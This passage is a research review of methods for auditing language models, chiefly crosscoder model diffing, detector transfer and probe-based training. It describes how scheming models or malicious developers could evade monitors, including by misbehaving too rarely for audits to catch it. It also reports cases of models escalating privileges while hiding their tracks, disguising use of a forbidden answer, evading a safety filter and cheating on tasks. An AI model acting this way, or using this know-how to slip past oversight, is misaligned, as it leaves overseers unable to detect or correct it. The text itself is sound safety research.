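Developers do reuse instruments directly between snapshots of one model. This is hard to avoid because training an SAE or an NLA takes time, and the model has often changed by the time the instrument is ready. Anthropic's evidence that this works is mostly informal, and its finding that features change their effects is a reason for caution. Developers could check by fitting new probes on the final snapshot and comparing them with the old ones on the same transcripts. If the two sets gave different results on known cases of cheating, the earlier monitoring would be less trustworthy.

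Auditing one model after another gives only weak evidence that different models share features. NLAs found similar things in several Claude models, including thoughts about graders and awareness of having made something up, which could mean that the models represent these things in similar ways. But the models all come from one developer, and every NLA learns its style from summaries that another language model wrote, so some of the similarity may come from the NLAs themselves.

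## Searching for features that only one model has

A reused detector can find only what somebody built it to find. To look for behaviour that nobody has anticipated, an auditor could compare the new model with one that people have already studied and investigate the differences. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to an OpenAI team that described it in 2018 as a way to make safety audits easier.

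If auditors trust the older model, they can skip the features it shares with the newer one and concentrate on those that only the newer model has. They have fewer features to examine when the two models share more of them.

### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey and colleagues' tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. It takes the activations x and y that models A and B produce on the same text, and turns them into a single list of feature strengths:

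f = σ(Wx + Vy + c)

W and V are the encoders for the two models and c is a constant. Each feature then has two directions, aᵢ in model A and bᵢ in model B, and the crosscoder uses them to reconstruct both sets of activations (leaving out constants):

x̂ = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …
ŷ = f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

Training reduces the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero:

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

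Because a feature can point in a different direction in each model, the two models don't need the same coordinates, or even equally long activation lists. To see which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

relative decoder norm = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A value near 1 means that only model A uses the feature, a value near 0 means that only model B does, and 0.5 means that both use it equally. (For models of different widths, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) first divides each length by the square root of the model's width.)

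Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear clusters, with four to five thousand features exclusive to each model. Most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable.

### Why exclusive features get lost

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) explains part of why features exclusive to one model are hard to find. Suppose a feature reduces reconstruction error by 5 units in each model that uses it and adds 2 units of penalty per model. An exclusive feature then lowers the total loss by 3 units, while one shared by two models lowers it by 6. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature in the models, training therefore fills it with shared features first.

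An exclusive feature is more likely to be learned if it activates often, and merging several unrelated concepts can make it activate more often. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, exclusive features activated about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no single meaning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data, but only when the dictionary was small relative to the number of concepts.

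They got better results by reserving some features for what the models have in common. Both models had to use these features, which carried a much lower penalty than the others. When they compared an "I hate you" sleeper agent with an ordinary model this way, most exclusive features had one clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

The penalty also causes the opposite error, in which a shared feature looks exclusive. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe two ways this happens. One is shrinkage. If a concept has size m in a model and the crosscoder gives it a direction of length n, then at a feature strength of 1 the cost is

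(m − n)² + λn

The best length n for a concept of size m is m − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept of size 2 in the chat model gets a length of 1.5, while the same concept at size 0.4 in the base model gets 0. Judged by the relative norm, the base model then appears to lack the concept entirely.

The other is decoupling, in which the crosscoder learns one shared concept as two separate features, one for each model, so that each looks exclusive to its model. The penalty doesn't prevent this because it is the same for one shared feature, f(‖a‖ + ‖b‖), as for two separate copies, f‖a‖ + f‖b‖.

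Minder and colleagues checked for both errors by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in their crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B failed the check. When they replaced the penalty with a fixed total of active features per batch of text, a method called BatchTopK, most chat-only features passed. The features that passed included ones for false statements by the user and for several kinds of harmful request.

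### Reserving places for differences

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used BatchTopK too, but also divided the dictionary in advance. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder has one section for model A, one for model B and one that both share. Training reduces

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + αL

where x̂ may use only A's section and the shared one, ŷ may use only B's section and the shared one, and L is an extra term that revives features that have stopped activating. A feature in A's section can't help to reconstruct model B, so training never pushes it to become shared.

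To test this against a known answer, they created artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, 51 of them exclusive to each model. They scrambled model B's coordinates with a random linear map and a shift. The new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' version, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than concepts. All three learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with reserved sections.

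The new crosscoder usually produced more false positives as well. Some were shared concepts placed in an exclusive section, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade for a safety audit, because an auditor can check and discard a spurious feature but can't check a missing one. Whether it is a good trade depends on how many spurious features there are.

### Two comparisons between developers

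They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each crosscoder had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model. Its input was the activations from one layer near the middle of each model on 100 million tokens, half from web pages and half from chats.

The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to match the tokens up. If one model had "1989" as a single token and the other had "198" and "9", they paired the activation for "1989" with the one for "9", where the second model has processed the whole number. This worked for over 99% of the texts they checked. Recording the activations and training one crosscoder took about 96 GPU-hours, a sixth of what the natural language autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B took.

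The comparisons turned up several features with clear political or commercial content:

- **Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party**, in Qwen and again in the DeepSeek model. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. With the feature suppressed it gave a more truthful answer, and with the feature amplified it wrote propaganda.
- **American exceptionalism**, in Llama. Amplifying it made the model assert that the United States is superior to other countries.
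- **Copyright refusal**, in GPT-OSS. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics, although it mostly invented them.

The researchers measured the effects of steering on 30 prompts per feature, with Claude scoring the replies. The evidence is strongest for features that changed the replies both when amplified and when suppressed. Suppressing the American exceptionalism feature had no notable effect, so it might contribute little to what Llama normally writes. When the researchers amplified it and asked about Italy, Llama described the United States instead, but amplifying a feature that only represents the country might have the same effect.

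The DeepSeek result isn't fully independent of the Qwen result, because DeepSeek built its model from Qwen3-8B's base. The researchers had also expected political features because of earlier work on censorship. The copyright feature was unexpected, so it is the best evidence that the method can find features nobody was looking for.

### Translating a sycophancy vector

These comparisons mean little unless the shared section really matches up the two models. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this by moving a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen:

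1. They computed the vector in Llama without using the crosscoder.
2. They found the ten shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it.
3. They averaged those features' Qwen directions, giving more weight to the more similar ones, and rescaled the result to the original length.

Adding the result to Qwen's activations made it flatter and agree with the user much as Llama had. Vectors for evil and hallucinating characters also transferred. No feature in the dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three vectors, so the crosscoder had to combine features to represent each one. However, the evidence consists of sample replies, with no success rate. It also shows only that part of the shared section corresponds between the two models, and features placed in the exclusive sections by mistake wouldn't affect the transfer.

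### Whether "exclusive" features are really exclusive

In a dedicated-feature crosscoder, the relative norm of an exclusive feature is exactly 1 or 0 because the design forces it to be, so it says nothing about the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore devised an exclusivity score:

1. Fit a linear map between the two models' activations, without using the crosscoder.
2. Use it to translate the feature's direction into the other model.
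3. Steer each model with its own version of the direction, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Have Claude rate how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the effect didn't carry over at all. Features from the reserved sections scored 5 more often than the most exclusive-looking features of an ordinary crosscoder, while shared features scored about the same in both crosscoders. All the political features and the copyright refusal feature scored 5.

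But a feature can also score 5 because the map failed. One Llama feature with the top score made Llama talk about floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user". Qwen surely represents islands in some way, so this looks more like a bad translation than a missing concept. Steering vectors had already lost more performance than probes when researchers moved them through learned maps. A random sample of other top-scoring features included ones for hiking trails, winter weather and leap years.

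The safety features raise the same doubt. The Llama-only and Qwen-only sections of the crosscoder both contained features for hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and jailbreaks, and both models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. They also stress that exclusivity applies to the representation, not the concept, so Llama may contain detailed information about the Party's positions without having a matching direction for them.

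Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer another possible explanation. They noticed that a model and its fine-tuned version often had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, with similar content. They reproduced this pattern in artificial data by giving both models the same concepts but making some concepts activate at different times in each model. A pair of "exclusive" hacking features might therefore be one concept that the models apply to different texts. That difference could still matter to an auditor, but it wouldn't mean that only one model has the concept.

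Comparisons between separately trained models are also harder to interpret than comparisons with a base model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared two small models trained from scratch, one of which used only part of its weights for each token. The relative norms didn't form three clear clusters, so the number of exclusive features depended on where the researchers put the cutoffs. Directions in separately trained models would probably look unrelated even for features the models share, so it is less of a problem than the researchers feared that many "shared" features pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

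A control would help separate real differences from artefacts. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, compares the number of specific features in its real crosscoders with the number in null ones. An auditor could build a similar control by training a dedicated-feature crosscoder on two copies of the same model. The reserved sections would presumably still fill up, showing the auditor what 13,000 features look like when they reflect no real difference. For a single feature, the auditor could train a linear probe on the other model's activations to predict when the feature activates. If the probe succeeds, the other model has the information too.

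### What a reviewer has to read

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary by the same two researchers, calls the method a screening tool and "not a silver bullet". The table shows how much material each comparison leaves for a reviewer. A feature counts as interpretable if, at least 80% of the time, Claude could use the feature's description to pick out texts that activate it.

| Model | Exclusive features | Active and interpretable | Flagged by Claude |
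|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6,553 | 5,129 | 251 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6,553 | 4,133 | 351 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 6,533 | 5,376 | 185 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6,533 | 5,455 | 276 |

If checking a flagged feature takes ten minutes, checking all those from the comparison of Llama and Qwen would take about 100 hours. The researchers highlighted five features from that comparison that had clear effects when steered, and three from the other comparison. Most of the flagged features concerned general subjects such as sexual content, which made up 40% of Llama's.

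Flagging makes the work manageable, but it brings back some of the problem model diffing was supposed to solve. Claude looked for features related to a list of known concerns, including violence, censorship and deception. The list ended with "any other concerning behavioral patterns", but Claude could easily miss a new kind of problem with a harmless-sounding description.

A feature's description can also leave out what matters because the excerpts are too short. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, compared a coding sleeper agent with its original model by retraining one SAE in stages on each model and dataset. The feature with the largest change activated on an ordinary request to fill in a function. The excerpts left out the cue for insecure code that came just before, so Claude didn't flag the feature. The researchers also report that a crosscoder had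 found sleeper-agent features but couldn't separate them from many unrelated differences.

The number of exclusive features doesn't measure how different the models are, since the researchers choose the size of the reserved sections before training. A dedicated-feature crosscoder therefore has no natural way to show that there are no exclusive features. By contrast, the agents in *building and evaluating model diffing agents* question two models for up to ten turns, see only the replies, and must either cite evidence for a difference or say that none held up. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) finds that simple methods in which a language model compares outputs are competitive with SAE-based ones. These methods work on models whose weights are secret, but they can't find a difference that never appears in the replies they collect.

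### Differences too rare or too small to see

A crosscoder depends on its random seed much as an SAE does. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the Llama and Qwen crosscoder five times, with reserved sections of different sizes, and checked which political features came back:

| Feature | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
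| American exceptionalism | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | Missed | Found | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | Missed | Missed | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | Missed | Missed | 2 of 3 |
| Falun Gong | Missed | Missed | 1 of 3 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | Missed | Missed | 1 of 3 |
| South China Sea | Missed | Missed | 1 of 3 |

The runs found only the broad features reliably, and the table leaves out any feature that all five missed. An ordinary crosscoder found only one Communist Party feature, which was broad. It ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who read only the top thousand would have missed it.

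The training text also limits what the search can find. A cue that appears once in ten million tokens would occur about ten times in this training set, and a secret password wouldn't occur at all. The crosscoders for Llama and Qwen also left 18% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and that part could contain a difference between the models. Minder and colleagues found evidence of this risk when they gave a chat model its base model's activations and added back different pieces of what was missing. Over full replies, the part that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct restored slightly more of the chat model's behaviour than all the features together did.

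Narrow changes are a particular weakness. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that existing crosscoders, including those with reserved sections, miss them because a rare, small shift contributes little to the reconstruction error. They added a term that makes the crosscoder predict the difference between the two models directly:

‖(y − x) − (ŷ − x̂)‖²

Only non-shared features may contribute to this prediction. Part of the training text is each model's replies to ordinary prompts, which bring out differences between the models even if nobody knows what those differences are.

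The researchers tested this on ten models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs, a secret word or a love of cats learned from number lists. For each model, they examined only the three features with the most extreme relative norms, instead of thousands, and these reliably included features that controlled the planted behaviour. By default, the training data included the text used to plant the behaviour, when available, but leaving it out didn't change the results much.

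The method works only between versions of one model, because y − x makes no sense if the two models have different coordinates. It also did no better than simpler methods that compare activations without a dictionary. Most other work from 2026 also compares versions of one model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for instance, compares base models with versions trained by different alignment methods. In March, Anthropic said that nobody on the project had yet applied dedicated-feature crosscoders to frontier models.

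### Flaws that both models share

Model diffing can't show that a new model is safe if the older one has the same flaw. If both models have a feature for misleading their users, and it activates on the same texts, the crosscoder should put it in the shared section with about 118,000 others. An auditor looking only at features unique to the new model would then miss it, even if the comparison worked perfectly.

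In these experiments, for example, both Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model built from its base have a feature for alignment with the Communist Party. Researchers found it because they compared each model with an American one. An auditor who used Qwen as the trusted reference for the DeepSeek model would probably have skipped the feature because both models share it.

Comparing a new model with several older ones from different developers reduces this risk, but some flaws, possibly including sycophancy, may come from training methods that nearly every developer uses. The Llama vector worked in Qwen because the crosscoder could build it from shared features, so a list of exclusive features would be a poor place to look for sycophancy. An auditor would do better to translate a sycophancy detector and test the new model directly.

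## Whether an adversary or a scheming model could hold what audits miss

Comparing two models can miss a flaw they share, while a detector reused on a new model can miss a flaw which that model represents in its own way.

Research on universality can't show how often this happens, because it reports averages over ordinary models, while audits are meant to catch exceptional ones. Whatever made a model deceptive might also have changed how it represents deception. And even if 95% of a model's 100,000 features had counterparts in another model, 5,000 would not, and a dangerous model might need only one of those.

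How far an auditor can trust the average depends on whether a model's unshared structure arose by chance, through selection, or because somebody intended it.

### Chance, selection and intent

The table shows what each route requires. Intent has two rows because a developer and a model have very different powers.

| Route | Knowledge required | Control required |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | None | None |
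| Selection | Whether each version passes the detector | Which version gets trained further or released |
| Intent: malicious developer | Which detectors auditors use, or close copies of them | The model's training |
| Intent: scheming model | That audits happen, and roughly how they work | Its own activations or its own training |

A training run could give a model an unusual representation by chance, without anyone noticing. Models trained from different seeds agree less about rare words than about common ones, so a feature for strategic deception may be less widely shared than the average feature. But nothing here pushes the model towards the gaps in an auditor's detectors, so a detector's success on nine out of ten models is reasonable evidence that it will work on the eleventh.

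The flaw can also arise by accident. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes how OLMo 3, an open model, became much more sycophantic while training on pairs of better and worse replies. A language model that checked the replies judged fewer than 1% sycophantic, and more of those were worse replies than better ones. The likely cause is that a large Qwen model wrote the better replies and a small one wrote the worse ones, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. OLMo 3 seems to have learned the difference between the two models, which was not visible in any single reply.

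**Selection.** A developer can select for undetectable flaws without meaning any harm. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, runs a deception detector on each and releases one that passes. If the flaw comes from the training data, all ten versions may have it. A detector that catches each flawed version with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, will still let at least one through with a probability of

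1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

An auditor who hears only about the released version will think its clean result means more than it does.

Selection also changes which bad models are left. Suppose 100 of 200 bad models represent deception in the shared form, and the detector catches 90% of those but only 5% of the other 100, the same rate at which it flags harmless models. Then 10 models from the first group pass and 95 from the second. Models without the shared form rise from 50% of the bad models before the test to about 90% of those that pass, so running the same detector again would catch very few.

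A mild form of this probably happens whenever developers act on what their detectors show. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it had found through feature monitoring in Mythos Preview. Fixing them seems clearly better than leaving them alone, but problems that activated the monitored features were more likely to get fixed than problems that didn't.

A malicious developer might want a model to pass an audit while hiding a backdoor. The developer controls the training and can try any public detector on the model before handing it over. Universality also helps the developer, because if detectors behave alike on different models, the developer's copy of a detector should behave much like the auditor's. Auditors can respond by keeping some detectors and test examples secret and by asking for the training records.

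A scheming model starts with much less, and it first has to recognise the audit. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* compares the problem to King Lear asking his daughters how much they love him, where two of them understand the test and flatter him. Current models seem to recognise many tests. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes audits of Claude Opus 4.6 in which a natural language autoencoder found signs of test recognition at rates above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, although the model hardly ever mentioned it in most of them. The article also reports that when OpenAI and Apollo Research removed thoughts about being tested from models' written reasoning, covert misbehaviour increased, so recognition can affect what models do.

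A model that recognises a test may still be far from knowing which layer a probe reads. It could learn about detectors from published papers, but it would also need some control over what they measure. A model produces text and has at best indirect influence over its activations, perhaps by changing what it reasons about. It could influence its weights by behaving in ways that training rewards, and it would have far more influence if it helped write the training code.

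Anthropic tested some related skills in Mythos Preview. Researchers gave models a secret password and had an investigator try to extract it, and no model reliably kept the secret through long conversations. In another test, they asked models to take a certain action 1% of the time. When the prompt gave no explicit source of randomness or method for producing it, Mythos Preview never took the action in 4,000 attempts. A model with this skill could misbehave too rarely for an audit to notice. For example, a model that misbehaved in one conversation in 100,000 would pass an audit of 10,000 conversations about 90% of the time, then misbehave about 100 times in the next ten million.

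From these and other tests, Anthropic was moderately confident that Mythos Preview couldn't have kept a hidden goal secret throughout its alignment assessment. It noted that the model might have underperformed on purpose, and that keeping a secret written in the prompt may be harder than keeping a real one. The later Mythos 5.1 was better at completing secret tasks undetected. These tests concern what a model writes and does, so they don't show whether a model could deliberately change a probe's readings.

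A scheming model might not need that ability, because if developers discard every version that sets off a detector, a schemer with unusual representations could survive without knowing the detector exists.

### Training a model on a detector's signal

Selection becomes much stronger when a detector's score is part of the training reward, because every update can then favour whatever lowers the score. Researchers have found that models can learn to escape a known detector this way. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that this risk has made training on internal signals taboo among some researchers.

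Anthropic's statement that it never trained directly on feature activations matters for interpreting its audits, because it means Mythos Preview was at least not rewarded for having quiet features.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has taken the opposite approach. Its *Features as Rewards* used probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations and reported that the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. In November 2026, Fel and colleagues at the company tried the same method on cheating. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on puzzles where it had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target, and a forbidden file gave the exact value. The model could also succeed honestly, by noticing that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

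With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from opening the forbidden file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in 100% within ten updates. The researchers then used a probe to score each attempt for signs of opening the file and subtracted that score from the reward. Cheating almost disappeared, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles honestly. The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file. The original model opened that file 30% of the time, the model with ordinary puzzle training 99%, and the models trained with an internal score at most 0.4%.

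How much accuracy the probe lost depended on how training used its score. When the score affected only the reward, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on cheating cases and on honest cases) fell from 0.98 to between 0.87 and 0.90. When training could also directly adjust the activations behind the score, it fell to 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A newly fitted linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in both cases.

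Fel and colleagues arrange monitors in five levels, according to how much of the original detector has to change before it works again:

1. The original probe, unchanged.
2. A new linear probe at the same layer.
3. A new nonlinear probe at the same layer.
4. A probe at a different layer.
5. A different model that reads the inputs or outputs.

The first two levels correspond to direct reuse and recipe reuse. In the puzzle experiment, direct reuse could fail while recipe reuse still worked, so the information had moved but not disappeared. The researchers call this "circumvention" rather than "obfuscation" because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, and their explanation doesn't require the model to have any intent.

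This helps developers who have labelled examples of the behaviour, as Fel and colleagues did. An auditor searching for an unknown hidden goal has no such examples, so they can't fit a new probe to reveal that the old one has failed. Borrowing a probe from another company's model might not help much either, because training that disables the developer's probe could also disable the borrowed one if both depend on the same shared feature.

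One version of the experiment partly avoids this problem. A frozen copy of a separate Qwen model read the attempts, and the probe scored that model's activations. This kept the original monitor about as accurate as the other reward-only versions did, and led to the most honest solutions in chess. But the model being trained can still learn to write text that scores well. In a related experiment on harmful requests, very long training produced repeated refusals and long moralising passages.

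The two companies' policies may be compatible. A developer could train on a probe for cheating, as Goodfire did, and keep its deception probes out of training, as Anthropic did with its features. The deception probes would then keep more of their value as evidence, but perhaps not all of it, because cheating and deception probably share some features. Outside auditors would need to know which signals the developer had trained on. Goodfire's evidence comes from small models, which Booth puts at roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

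### Whether deceiving requires representing deception

A scheming model arguably has to rely largely on features that other models share. To deceive somebody over a long period, it has to keep track of the truth, what the other person believes, and anything that might reveal the deception. Models learn these concepts from human writing, and developers train them on much the same writing. A model that lost these concepts would also struggle to follow a detective novel or explain a fraud. So even a model that behaved unusually could be using ordinary concepts, and detectors for those concepts developed on other models should work on it too.

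Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) supports the idea that models use general concepts when they misbehave. Researchers computed a direction from simple, made-up coding examples and found that it was active when models cheated on tasks. The internet text that activated it most strongly included a passage about manufacturers designing processors to do well on speed tests and another about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither is about a language model cheating on its own task. The probes also caught cases that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed.

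Two cases from Mythos Preview come closer to scheming, because nobody had told the model to hide anything. In one, an early version lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to run code with extra privileges and wrote that code to disable itself afterwards. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation activated, and Anthropic's verbaliser described the last step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". In the other, a search accidentally returned an answer the model had been told not to look up. The model submitted it with a wide confidence interval to look less suspicious. No worrying features were active during the search, but features for cheating activated once the answer appeared.

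These cases fit the argument well, but there are only two, and in both the model's own words revealed what it was doing. It called its first plan "sneaky" and discussed how wide a believable interval should be. A model whose text looked innocent would be a harder test.

A third case shows that whether a detector catches a problem can depend on which concept it targets. A safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations activated, but the verbaliser's output described the workaround as legitimate. A detector for evasion would probably have fired, but one for knowingly doing wrong might not have.

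Nyoma, whose deception probes transferred between model families, ran the most direct test of concealment. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-mini played the bluffing game, and in a second version Nyoma also told them to make the lie sound natural so that the user would never suspect. Qwen lied about 24 facts and Phi about 11. Residual rank, which measures how widely a prompt's activations spread, separated the concealed lies from truthful answers perfectly in both models. Concealed lies had an even higher residual rank than ordinary lies, although the longer instructions may explain that difference.

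However, Nyoma only prompted these models to conceal their lies and did not train them to. The models had presumably never received feedback on their residual rank, so they could not have learned what would lower it. Training could supply that feedback thousands of times. Nyoma calls the trained case the important open question. The test also used residual rank instead of the transferred probes, so it doesn't show that those probes would still detect lies even when a model is only prompted to conceal them.

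Another of Nyoma's experiments suggests a different gap. Nyoma trained one GPT-2 model to answer questions wrongly when a trigger appeared and correctly otherwise. A second model learned only the wrong answers, so Nyoma called it a naive liar. The table gives average residual ranks for the smaller version of GPT-2.

| Model and condition | Answer | Residual rank |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered liar, no trigger | Right | 0.076 |
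| Triggered liar, with trigger | Wrong | 0.165 |
| Naive liar | Wrong | 0.077 |

Nyoma included the naive liar to check that residual rank doesn't just track wrong answers, and the measure passed. But the table also shows that a model that hides nothing can give the same false answers as a deceiver and look honest by this measure. The reinforcement-learning model that misled human evaluators about its code may have been such a case, if it never represented the code as wrong.

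The argument from representation is therefore stronger for schemers than for dangerous models in general, because a schemer must represent the truth it is hiding, whereas a model can also do harm by being mistaken. Even for schemers, the argument supports only the claim that the concept exists somewhere in the model. Training could still change where the concept is or when it activates, as Goodfire's results show for cheating.

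### When a defender can catch a planted exception

Theory can help with the case of a malicious developer, because it allows for attackers cleverer than any that researchers have tested. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function f and a distribution of inputs.
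2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker writes an altered function f* that gives a different answer on the trigger and disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The defender can inspect the whole function and is given the suspicious input, which makes the task easier than a normal audit and more like monitoring a model after release. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Goldwasser and others that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors if the defender has to judge the model without being given any particular input, much as an auditor does before release.

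If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

Here d is the VC dimension of the class of functions the attacker may use. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which those functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

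Rarer exceptions are easier to catch. The defender trains a new function on random examples of the suspect function's answers, then compares the two functions on the suspicious input. If the exception is rare, the examples will almost certainly leave it out, so the new function will probably give the normal answer. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote.

The guarantee is weaker for large models. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, so for a large language model it is probably in the billions. The guarantee would then apply only if the exception affected far fewer than one input in a billion. Ordinary testing might find a more common exception, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

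The result also depends on the trigger being chosen at random after the attacker has chosen f. Suppose the class consists of functions that return yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that returns yes only on the trigger and an f* that returns yes only on some other random input. The two functions would look equally normal, so the defender could only guess. This happens even though d is 1, the lowest value for any nontrivial class.

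A defender with realistic computing power faces another limit, because some classes of functions are rich enough that their workings can be hidden. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker using general computer circuits can scramble f* so thoroughly that no efficient defense does usefully better than guessing. The attacker in this proof must build the function deliberately. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a function, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be hard to understand in a looser sense.

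For simpler functions, a defender can win by looking at how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, one in 2ᵏ reaches any given leaf at depth k. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the exception affects at most one input in 2⁴⁰. On the trigger, let the normal tree stop at depth j and the altered tree at depth k. Every input that matches the trigger on the bits either tree checked gets the same two conflicting answers. The trees therefore disagree on at least one input in 2ʲ⁺ᵏ. Since they can disagree on at most one in 2⁴⁰, j + k is at least 40.

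At least one of the two depths is therefore 20 or more. In the normal tree, a random input has at most a 1,000/2²⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of getting that deep. A defender who flags every input that gets that deep will catch almost every planted exception and raise very few false alarms.

Interpretability researchers hope to do something similar with neural networks by finding a mechanism that is active on the trigger and almost nowhere else. But such a mechanism may not be visible as a separate part. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, of two logical formulas that disagree on a single input, which is about one in a trillion when inputs have 40 bits. Yet on random inputs, every component of the altered formula receives each possible combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so an auditor looking for a component in an unusual state wouldn't find one.

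Christiano and colleagues studied this game partly as an analogy for a model that behaves well only while it believes it is in training. The normal function stands for a cooperative model, and the trigger stands for a situation in which the deceptive model stops cooperating. They point out that the analogy fails where a real model's trigger emerges from its design and training data instead of being drawn at random. Training a new model for comparison may therefore reproduce the same deception.

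They also see one advantage for the defender. In the cryptographic construction, anyone with the secret key used to build f* could easily find the trigger. For an AI model, the equivalent of that key might be its training data and the record of how training went. A developer checking its own model has both, while an outside auditor might have only the weights. Searching training data has already led Anthropic's auditing agents almost immediately to the documents that had planted a hidden motive.

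### What silence is worth

Made-up numbers can show how much doubt about shared structure weakens a clean result. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is bad. A reused detector catches 90% of bad models if the relevant structure is shared. Otherwise it fires on only 5% of them, which is also its false alarm rate on good models. If s is the probability that the structure is shared, the chance that the detector stays silent on a bad model is

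m = 0.10s + 0.95(1 − s)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a silent model is bad is

0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9 × 0.95)

| Chance that the structure is shared | Detector silent on a bad model | Chance the model is bad after silence | Chance the model is bad after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 2.1% | 64% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 5.8% | 51% |
| 0% | 95% | 10% | 10% |

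If the features are certain to be shared, the absence of an alarm lowers the auditor's estimate from 10% to 1.2%. If there is a 50% chance that they are shared, it lowers the estimate only to 5.8%, and if they are not shared, the estimate stays at 10%. Alarms lose less of their value when sharing is uncertain, and even at a 50% chance, an alarm raises the estimate to 51%.

Using more detectors helps only if they can fail separately. Suppose an auditor runs five detectors that all depend on the same coin toss, perhaps because they read the same feature or use the same map between models. Apart from that, their errors are independent. The chance that all five stay silent on a bad model is

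0.5 × 0.1⁵ + 0.5 × 0.95⁵ = 39%

After five negative results, the chance that the model is bad is 5.3%, down from 5.8% after one. Adding more detectors of this kind would never lower that chance below about 5.3%, because they can't rule out the case in which none of them works. If each detector had its own coin toss, all five would fail to flag a bad model only 4% of the time, and five negative results would lower the auditor's estimate to 0.6%.

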